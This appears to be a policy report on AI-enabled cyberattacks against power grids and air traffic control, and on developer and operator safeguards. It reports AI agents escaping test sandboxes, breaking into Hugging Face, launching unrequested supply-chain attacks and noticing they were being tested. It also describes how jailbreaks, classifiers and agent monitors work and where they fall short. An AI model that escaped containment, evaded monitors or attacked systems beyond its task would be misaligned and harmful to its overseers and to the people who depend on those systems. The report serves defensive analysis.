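Van der Merwe doubts that the $100 billion scenario should trigger costly measures specifically to prevent it. In his view, an AI system that let low-skilled people carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other fields, so developers would already have reason to restrict it. The most capable states may be able to carry out the attack without AI, and outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so it is unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

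This argument is fairly convincing for the two groups, but it applies less well to attackers in between. A skilled ransomware gang or a smaller state might gain the most from AI and worry less about retaliation. The argument about states also depends on peace. A blackout in Caracas accompanied the American raid that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and Georgia Tech attributes it to a digital attack.

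Another advantage of the $10 billion level is that AI developers could act on it before a model was capable of causing the larger blackout. Van der Merwe still finds the $100 billion scenario useful for understanding the range of attacks below it.

### How much a blackout would cost

The cost of a blackout is uncertain. In Lloyd's 2015 scenario, an attack leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without power, according to Insurance Journal. SecurityBrief UK reports an estimated loss of about $243 billion, rising above $1 trillion in an extreme version. The main version's loss is about $2,600 per person affected, compared with $1,000 in van der Merwe's. Differences in how long the power stays off could explain much of the gap.

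Researchers also disagree about how a long blackout would affect society. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about severe AI risks, argues that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could effectively be a superweapon, causing harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons. Johansmeyer (2025) compared several past blackouts and found no significant civil unrest. He also notes that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible.

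Johansmeyer's evidence is better because it comes from real blackouts, but few of those lasted a week across an area with 100 million people. The comparison with nuclear weapons would need an estimate of deaths, but van der Merwe's figure is in dollars. Patients could die in a hospital that loses power for a week, even if there are no riots.

### What carries over to aviation

GovAI's study covers only the grid, so applying its findings to aviation is an inference. Coordination may be less of an obstacle in aviation because a few central systems serve the whole country. In November 2026, one badly installed router disrupted radar and radio at most of the country's en-route centres. An attacker who found an equally important component might not need to attack dozens of targets.

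But stopping flights costs much less per day than a long blackout. Van der Merwe's blackout scenario implies losses of about $14 billion a day, while a complete closure of American airspace would cost roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a day. Flights would have to stop for about a month to cause a $100 billion loss, but two or three days would be enough to cause a $10 billion one. A $10 billion attack on aviation could plausibly be easier than a blackout that costs the same, although nobody has tested whether an AI agent could carry out such an attack on aviation.

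Human controllers also make it harder for an attack on air traffic control to cause harm. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital obstacle between an attacker and the intended effect, and says they help systems withstand and recover from attacks. It warns that putting AI into critical systems could weaken both protections. Software might keep acting on bad data that a controller would question.

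None of these figures measures the chance of a collision. An attack with false data could kill hundreds of people while causing far less than $10 billion in damage, so a dollar threshold would miss some of the attacks that matter most in aviation.

### Worms that spread without coordination

Computer worms offer a way around the coordination problem because they copy themselves from machine to machine. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions of both could plausibly have reached about $100 billion. WannaCry, for example, stopped after seven hours because it contained an accidental off switch.

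They argue that developing what they call an "elite exploit" is much harder than any other step. Such an exploit uses a flaw in widely used software, spreads without any action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. The attackers of 2017 didn't have to develop one, because the Shadow Brokers' leak that April supplied suitable tools. Both worms used them within two months.

To estimate how AI might change the risk, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. They asked respondents to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop an elite exploit. They also assumed that anyone could download the AI, without safeguards. Under those conditions:

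- the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled;
- the median estimate of total yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These estimates assume that AI reaches that level, and don't include the probability that it will. The median expert expected it to do so in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. But the survey ended in January 2026, before Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They don't think the condition had been met when they wrote, because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. They can't rule out that a freely downloadable model of similar ability would meet it.

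The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and they disagreed widely about how willing states would be to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti describe the numbers as guides to the order of magnitude.

AI might also make elite exploits less necessary. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers, led by Nicolas Papernot, built a prototype worm that spread across a test network without human help. They say such a worm could target any known flaw. If it can choose a different flaw for each machine, it doesn't need a single exploit that works almost everywhere. But a test network is much easier for a worm to spread across than the internet, and updated machines would have fewer known flaws to exploit.

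In aviation, a worm would probably do the most damage to airlines and airports, which use many ordinary office computers. The disruption could resemble the CrowdStrike failure, except that technicians would also have to stop the worm from reinfecting machines while they repaired them.

### When agents might be capable enough

A simple extrapolation of test results suggests that, between 2028 and 2030, AI agents could become able to attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The extrapolation estimates when models will be able to complete month-long tasks half the time.

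In February 2026, models could complete software tasks about six and a half hours long. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a little under five doublings away. If the length doubles every seven months, models would reach a month in late 2028. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI measured for cyber tasks, they would reach it around the end of 2027.

Both dates assume that the trend continues and that success on test tasks carries over to real networks. An agent also needs skills that these tests barely cover, such as paying for its own computing and surviving attempts to shut it down. But criminals can do serious harm without such an advanced agent. Ransomware attackers have taken around four days on average to go from entering a network to locking it, so an agent that could work alone for a few days might be enough.

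Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much earlier date for a different capability. In a September 2026 essay, he warned that in 6–12 months (March to September 2027) a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. He was describing a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face but with similar misaligned behaviour, and his warning was not a prediction that the takeover will happen.

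Reports differ about how much damage Amodei meant. IBTimes UK and Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, give hundreds of billions of dollars, while Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* gives billions. Amodei can see unreleased models, which is a reason to take his timeline seriously. But these accounts include no published calculation that supports either six months or twelve, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its competitors.

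Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also warned of major incidents as early as 2027 if companies and governments fail to improve their security, according to Rai. He said current systems couldn't do as much damage as might become possible in the coming years.

According to Astera, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that attackers will probably begin using intelligent malware against power stations, medical institutions and airports by 2028. Astera relied on the Russian outlet RBC, which relied on The Guardian. British intelligence assessments normally use "likely" for a chance of 55–75%, but that range can't be assumed for "probably" here, after two retellings and a translation. The outlook also concerns attempted attacks on such places, so an attack on an airport's check-in desks would fit it even if air traffic control kept running.

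### What former officials expect

For *The Big One*, Axios asked seven former senior officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. Several named water and electricity as possible targets. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, included travel and logistics among his, but expected an attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry rather than everything at once.

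Former CIA director Michael Hayden was the most certain, saying an attack on an unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps in one year or five. He didn't define the scale, so his prediction would be hard to check. The reporters asked mainly what an attack would look like and what worried the experts most. The experts' answers help identify possible targets but are weak evidence of how likely an attack is.

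In general, the people Axios interviewed considered an escalation that nobody intended no less probable than a deliberate strike on a chosen target. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, described how a state that had secretly broken into food or water systems could cause an outage if it lost control of its agent. Fear of American retaliation would discourage a deliberate attack but wouldn't prevent this kind of accident.

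Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, fears a similar worst case. According to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian account of a Financial Times analysis, he has in mind a more powerful version of WannaCry or NotPetya that gets out of control, forcing ambulances to turn back and leaving shops unable to take payments. He thinks it would probably not be fully automated. This scenario fits Halstead and Righetti's analysis better than the idea of an AI that deliberately takes over the internet.

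### The case for doubt

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks talk of AI acting entirely on its own distracts from attacks people are already carrying out. According to Adevărul, he considers the situation less serious than people like to imagine but more serious than most realise. He agrees with Amodei that people will die, though for different reasons. He expects AI to help human attackers learn how industrial equipment works and reuse what they learned from earlier attacks, such as those on Ukraine's grid.

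Lee's doubts are therefore more about the attacker than about the harm. He recalls a 2017 attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which could have caused a major accident if the malware hadn't unexpectedly shut the plant down. His company sells protection against such attacks, but the incident is still evidence that people were willing to endanger lives without help from modern AI.

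Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, disputes what the Hugging Face breach shows. He told Gulf News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was extremely lax. He said they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. His explanation doesn't require the agents to have had an agenda of their own.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, also blames the breach on negligence rather than a super-capable AI. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he may know more about the company than most critics but is also less independent of it. His view and Misra's are good reasons not to treat the breach as a small version of an internet takeover.

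John Thickstun of Cornell University calls the idea of a model spreading itself around the world completely unrealistic, because the most capable models need huge data centres to run. This objection is strong against an agent that has to copy itself onto ordinary computers, but weaker against a botnet whose hijacked machines run only small programs while the model runs elsewhere. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from new technologies, suggests that an agent could rent computing from a provider that didn't know what it was hosting, though the agent would then depend on the provider not finding out.

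The damage done by past attacks is another reason for doubt. In *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* (Transformer, 2025), Halstead pointed out that very large cyberattacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that even NotPetya, which cost $10 billion, didn't change the world. He also thought the AI of the time couldn't carry out attacks on the best-protected infrastructure. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that agents told to break into a network had produced results that "aren't great". Models have since completed AISI's simulated attacks, which makes the argument about capability much weaker, though the one about past damage still holds.

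Growth in recorded cyber extortion has not changed dramatically so far. Orange Cyberdefense found about 7,500 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, according to Adevărul. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 10,000, or 41% more than in 2025, compared with average growth of 36% a year since 2020. The government agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) expect advanced AI to speed up and amplify existing threats rather than create new types of attack, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Monthly Cyber Threats Report* (2026).

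### Speculation about the November outages

In November 2026, Microsoft, the FAA, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase suffered disruptions. IBTimes UK reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was 98% certain the incidents weren't cyberattacks and called them unrelated. He also told Fox News that an unnamed contact in the technology industry believed "SI", meaning superintelligence, could be responsible.

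The contact's suspicion became national news because a cabinet secretary repeated it, but he added no evidence and didn't explain where his 98% figure came from. Investigators and the companies have pointed to ordinary causes, including the FAA's router, a software bug at JPMorgan and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. Neither officials nor the companies reported any evidence of malicious AI activity.

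Several outages can easily occur close together by coincidence. Suppose 50 large organisations each have a newsworthy outage at random, on average once every two years. About 16% of months, or roughly two a year, would then have four or more such outages. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a cluster alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

AI could have contributed to some outages without attacking anything. It helps researchers find software flaws faster, which leaves administrators with more updates to install. Adevărul reports that American officials have linked rushed updates to several recent outages, including those at Microsoft and in air traffic control. This explanation is more plausible than a secret attack by a superintelligence, but the public accounts don't connect the FAA's router installation to an urgent security fix.

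### Why nobody has a reliable probability

Rai reports that the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 12% over five years, even with practical measures to reduce the risk. This figure combines cyberattacks with weapons, so one expert may have been thinking of a power cut while another was thinking of a pandemic. The share for cyberattacks cannot be calculated from the combined figure, let alone the share for aviation.

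Past attacks don't settle the question either. Since about mid-2025, criminals have used AI agents for much of the work in attacks, with no known catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were constant, a year and a half without one would rule out only a chance above about 86% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. The record before 2025 is much longer, but attackers had less capable tools then. Carissa Véliz of the University of Oxford warned, in the same article as Halstead and Schneier, that the lack of past data could make people feel safer than they are.

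The estimate is still uncertain when the problem is broken into steps. If the six conditions for a serious outage were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of meeting all six would be one in a million. If each had a 50% chance, it would be about 1.6%, more than 15,000 times higher. For several of the conditions, experts could reasonably give estimates as far apart as 10% and 50%.

Some of the missing information is also secret. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop WannaCry, told the Financial Times that most criminals have no reason to use advanced methods when phishing works. Major powers save tools for future operations, so outsiders see only the ones they use. A forecast based on public attacks could therefore be badly wrong about states even if it is about right for criminals.

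People's decisions can change the chance of an attack as well. Governments may go to war or make peace, a developer may release a model without safeguards, and utilities may heed a warning and fix the weakness it describes. Even a well-made estimate could be out of date within months, as the forecasts for elite exploits already seem to be.

Experts can estimate how much AI changes the risk of an attack more easily than the risk itself, because they can compare the risk with and without AI even if they disagree about the baseline probability. But without that probability, they can't calculate how much AI adds to the expected loss. If AI tripled the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack, the expected yearly loss would rise by $200 million if the chance had been 1%, or by $2 billion if it had been 10%.

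## Safeguards and monitoring at AI developers

A criminal who attacks a company through an AI developer's service has to get past the developer's safeguards as well as the victim's. The developer can refuse requests, monitor agents, close accounts and switch the model off. These measures do much less against someone who runs a downloaded model. They also offer no protection when the developer has turned them off, as OpenAI had done with its filters when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

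### Testing and capability thresholds

Developers test a model before release to decide which safeguards it needs. OpenAI requires risks to be sufficiently reduced before it releases a model at its High level, and it also requires safeguards during development at the Critical level. OpenAI says its threat scenarios for GPT-6 Astra include disrupting industrial control systems and other critical infrastructure.

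On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. In response, it began monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

A model below OpenAI's Critical threshold can still do serious damage. Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, wasn't involved in the Hugging Face breach, so the strictest rules didn't apply to the models that caused the summer's worst incident.

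Developers can test how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%, which is still more than 50 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 and its public version were also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

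Developers' own tests can produce different results from independent ones. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation its agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. AISI, however, found that a pre-release Astra completed unrequested supply-chain attacks far more often than Sol did. OpenAI's test closely resembles an incident the company was working to prevent, so AISI's result is probably the better guide to how Astra might behave in situations its developers hadn't anticipated.

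Testing a model after an incident can help developers tell whether the incident was a fluke. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July attack on a public software project, starting from one point in the record. Mythos 5 started the attack again in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

Outside testers often depend on the developer's cooperation. In September, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. By November AISI was involved again, testing the model behind Mythos 5.2 alongside METR and Frontier Design.

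### Restricting access to vetted users

A developer can keep a dangerous model away from most criminals by not offering it to the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The first partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, and in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* in The Indian Express. A Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Anthropic delayed wider access by four months to strengthen its safeguards.

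Vetting reduces the number of possible attackers, but each new organisation brings more employees whose accounts an attacker could steal. Not all vetted users work on defence. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Some defenders also hesitate to use the access they are offered. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, limited its first experiments to small datasets because it didn't want to put sensitive information on servers it doesn't control.

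Anthropic has since relied less on withholding models entirely. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three levels of access for security professionals, while the company's general models continued to block most cyber work. Mythos 5.2 and the widely available Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. A criminal can therefore get access to a version of Anthropic's most capable cyber model, so protection depends on Fable's safeguards working.

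OpenAI has a similar arrangement for Astra, with a level of access called Daybreak Blue for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a small working attack to prove that a flaw was real under standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

These results suggest that the standard safeguards block most open requests for help with attacks. They also show how much a criminal could gain by taking over a trusted account, which may be why OpenAI requires individual Daybreak Blue users to turn on extra account security. Even these users face limits, as Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work.

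In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber for authorised research into software flaws. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained the model to stay within the targets a researcher has permission to attack, and built a safety test based partly on the Hugging Face breach. These measures address an agent that goes beyond its permitted targets, but they would be little help against a user who lied about having permission.

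### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get around that training with prompts called jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreak attempts in OpenAI's cyber test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because the prompts came from programs that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models. But half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI did not use in training Astra, which makes the 91.5% figure more convincing.

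A refusal rate of 91.5% would be weak protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate programs that can check and block requests and answers. For Astra, a fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower model then judges whether the answer breaks the rules.

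OpenAI hired four private companies to attack Astra's safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that was serious by OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and the company says it has since added protections against them. OpenAI also acknowledges that any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks that work on many different requests, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

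In June 2026, a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls (legal limits on supplying a technology abroad) on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed a known problem, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new technique.

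Classifiers also block legitimate work, including efforts to stop attacks. When Hugging Face's staff were investigating the July breach, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from intruders, according to Siddik. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

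False alarms are hard to avoid because real attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million sessions are attacks, and a classifier catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless sessions. It would flag about 10,000 sessions, of which only 99 would be attacks. Blocking all 10,000 would anger many customers, but checking them by hand would take a lot of staff.

Anthropic has been trying to reduce such interruptions. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the number of blocks alone can't show whether the classifier is blocking fewer legitimate requests or letting more attacks through.

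### Checking accounts

A classifier that examines one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 divided its work into small tasks that looked harmless. OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread an operation over several sessions or accounts, so OpenAI also looks for patterns in an account's behaviour. It can apply stricter refusals to a suspicious account, restrict its access to cyber capabilities, or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole company.

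These checks work poorly against an attacker with a stolen account or key. They can also be slow. In two of the cases Anthropic has disclosed, an extortionist and a political activist each operated for about a month. A ban after a month may protect later victims, but an AI agent can lock an airline's computers within hours.

### Monitoring agents while they work

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover all the training and testing in which its models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system that replaced it in August. Classifiers check for warning signs inside the model as it produces each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. These check the agent's actions for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards.

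OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In July OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in, so the new process could have stopped them much earlier if it had worked as intended. But both 30-minute limits are targets, and neither includes the time before the system detects anything.

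Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A developer with less money, or less fear of another scandal, might monitor only some of its agents.

OpenAI now monitors customers' use of Astra in a similar way. The system can automatically pause or end a task, although in some set-ups it can only send an alert. It runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance, so the agent can do harm before the system responds. In one of OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw everything an agent did caught every case of it exploiting a planted weakness, probably because the actions were so blatant. Monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning is less dependable, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that it works less well for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

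### Isolating and stopping test agents

Isolation limits what an agent can reach if the other safeguards fail. After the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused, for two weeks, one kind of training for models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

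OpenAI also rebuilt the system that had let the agents out. It removed potentially vulnerable shared services, like the one the agents had used, and designed its networks so that breaking into one part shouldn't be enough to get online. By 18 November it was training its most advanced models without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Teams of its strongest models continually test the barriers by trying to escape. The company was also holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until the model met its safety standards. This account of the controls is OpenAI's own, and the earlier controls had also seemed adequate to the staff who restarted the tests in July.

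A simple mistake can break a test's isolation, as when an outside company left Anthropic's supposedly offline test connected to the internet. Siddik recommends that testers list every tool, password and network route an agent could use, check the routes before starting, and decide in advance who can pause the test. These precautions are a small burden compared with an intrusion into a real company. But they protect outsiders only during testing, because a customer's agent usually needs internet access to be useful.

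A developer can stop any agent running on its own computers if it knows which one to stop, but stopping the agent doesn't repair the damage. If the agent has already encrypted an airline's crew-scheduling system, the system stays locked, and any small programs the agent left in the network may keep running.

### Why open-weight models weaken these measures

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Its developer can't see what users do with it or cut off their access. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it to comply. Restricting access to the best models therefore gives defenders only a head start, which lasts until open-weight models become as capable.

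AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The table applies that lag to three recent events.

| Closed model | Date | Open-weight equivalent, at the same lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview first completes AISI's simulated company network | April 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| A newer Mythos Preview first completes AISI's simulated industrial control system | May 2026 | September to December 2026 |
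| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January to April 2027 |

These dates are rough, because a lag measured across many tasks may not apply to the longest attacks. But they suggest that criminals could soon have, or may already have, a model that matches the best models of spring 2026 and has no enforceable safeguards. To run a large model, they would still need expensive hardware or a provider willing to rent it to them.

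The lag could also shrink through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, which can transfer some of its abilities. Amodei said he worried less about lost business than about a copy with the dangerous abilities but not the safeguards. Open-weight models also help defenders, who can use them to examine attacks that a commercial model refuses to analyze and to process sensitive data without sending it to another company.

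### Computing power and payments

An agent that runs on an open-weight model still needs computers and money, so cloud providers and financial companies can act where the model's developer can't. Cloud providers can check who is renting their chips and look into sudden heavy use. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can check their customers' identities and freeze suspicious funds. Investigators can follow many cryptocurrency payments because most cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly.

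These controls matter most for an agent that has to support itself. An agent renting 50 data-centre chips at an assumed $3 an hour each would need about $108,000 a month, roughly equal to one ransom at the lower end of those demanded in the 2025 extortion campaign. If an exchange froze that payment, the agent might have to shut down within weeks.

An AI agent with human help could get around many of these checks. An accomplice could rent the chips under a false name or supply stolen keys. The agent could also use providers that accept cryptocurrency and ask few questions. Governments could require stricter identity checks for large rentals of computing power, but renters could move to countries without such rules. There seems to be no confirmed case of an AI agent supporting itself through crime, so nobody knows how well these controls would work against one. They would do little to stop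 a quick attack.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

Some of these safeguards have a legal basis. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain critical incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Frontier Governance Framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

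Important warnings may also go unreported under the law. Under SB 53, for example, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, though other kinds of incident have different criteria. The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody, so it may not have met the loss-of-control test.

Other safeguards depend on the developer's promises. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, but it can rewrite those practices. Access programmes for defenders and targets for responding to alerts are also voluntary.

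The US government has shown that it can force a developer to act quickly. In June, its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it restored later that month. Moon (2026) reports in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that Anthropic needed the government's permission to give selected organisations access again. The suspension was a powerful way to stop misuse, but defenders lost access too.

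That June, President Trump also signed an executive order setting up a framework for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to the Texas broadcaster KSAT. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that OpenAI supports mandatory national safety rules, and state laws until Congress acts.

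Vetting before release could catch a model whose safeguards are too weak for public use. It would have done little to prevent the break-ins at Hugging Face and the three organisations Anthropic's models reached, because those happened during testing. Preventing similar incidents would require rules on how developers test and monitor their models, and outside inspectors who can check that test networks are isolated.

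## Protecting air traffic control and other infrastructure

An AI developer's safeguards do little against a criminal who runs a downloaded model, so airports, power companies and waterworks also need their own defences. Most of these defences are older than AI agents and work the same way whoever is attacking. The main obstacles are cost, old equipment and the risk that a hurried improvement will cause an outage.

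### Interrupting an attack

In May 2025, CISA, the FBI and two other American agencies published a short list of priorities for protecting operational technology (OT). They advised operators to take control equipment off the public internet, replace default passwords, secure remote access, separate OT from office networks and practise running equipment by hand.

The first two steps cost little and would probably have prevented many of the attacks on American water systems in July 2026, when attackers picked controllers they could reach directly. But an engineer who looks after ten small waterworks still needs remote access to them, for example through a private encrypted connection with two-factor authentication.

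A firewall between the office network and the OT can block everything except a few necessary connections. Some operators instead install a one-way link, which lets readings out of the plant but no commands in. At the Monterrey water utility, only a password kept Claude out of the OT. A one-way link would have prevented it from reaching the login at all.

Limiting privileges reduces what an intruder can do with a stolen account. If a technician's account lets its user read a pump's pressure but not reprogram the pump, someone who steals the password can't reprogram it either. In the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated, controls on software changes remained effective even against agents with administrator accounts.

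An attacker can get past these defenses through a supplier, as European airports found when their check-in software failed in 2025. An operator can restrict when and how a supplier connects, ask what components its software contains, and require it to report break-ins. A small airport may have little power to insist on these terms if only two or three companies sell what it needs.

Unusual activity should be easier to spot in OT than in an office network, because a pump controller exchanges the same few messages with the same few computers every day. But someone has to respond to alerts quickly, because the agents in Unit 42's case took over much of a company in less than 10 hours. If an alert goes off on Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday, the attackers could already have control.

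The operator then needs to disconnect the affected part without stopping everything else. In November 2026 the FAA's network stabilised once L3Harris blocked two sites. An automatic limit on how many messages each site can send might have contained the flood much sooner.

Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, recommends routinely saving copies of systems in a known-safe state so that they can be restored after an attack. Operators should keep some copies offline, where ransomware can't reach them, and back up the controllers' programs and settings as well as office files. Braham was able to restart its treatment plant so quickly because it had a working backup.

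### Backups that fail for different reasons

A backup communications line helps air traffic control only if it works when the main line fails. AVweb's *FAA Modernization Is Getting Smarter, Faster And More Expensive* reports that in September 2026, the main circuit at Philadelphia's approach-control facility failed while a backup fibre line was already down, which disrupted traffic throughout the Northeast. Falcon (2025) reports that after the Dallas outage a year earlier, the FAA said L3Harris had failed to make sure that the backups worked.

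Regularly checking backup lines can greatly reduce outages. Suppose a main line and its backup are each out of service 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. Both would be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If nobody checks the backup and it is out of service 10% of the time, that rises to nearly nine hours a year.

The two lines also need to be independent. Lines from different companies may run through the same trench, where one digger can cut both. An attacker who takes over the system that manages the network might disable every line at once, so that system needs separate protection.

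Backup computers should ideally run different software from the main system. This would have helped in Britain in 2023, when one flight plan shut down both the main system and its backup. Maintaining two sets of software costs more, and staff have to learn both. A simpler backup that shows aircraft positions and little else might be enough to land the aircraft already in the air.

Manual fallback slows air traffic. In September 2025, a fault in Denver forced controllers to hand over flights manually, and delays averaged 30 to 45 minutes, according to The Standard's *More than 1800 flights disrupted at Dallas airports due to telecom*. Those delays are modest given that manual handovers keep flights moving, but controllers need regular practice to perform them safely with many aircraft.

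The FAA can also reduce traffic without stopping it. During the 2025 government shutdown, it ordered a 4% cut and planned to raise it in steps to 10% over a week. A similar plan could suit a network that had lost some of its capacity. But if controllers suspected that some of their data was false, they would have good reason to stop all departures until they knew which sources to trust.

New equipment needs just as much care. Before the router in Arkansas, 68 similar ones had been added to the FAA's network without trouble. At the 95% confidence level, that record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the full conversion involves more than 3,600 routers. Even a failure rate of 0.1% would mean three or four more failures, though most would probably stay local.

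It would be safer to test each new type of router with the old ones in a laboratory, including on a faulty line, and then install a few at times when a failure would disrupt few flights. A similar flood at 3 a.m. would have affected far fewer flights than one on a Friday afternoon. The FAA has usually done work at remote sites during the day and at major facilities at night, but MeriTalk reports that the agency is reconsidering the timing at remote sites.

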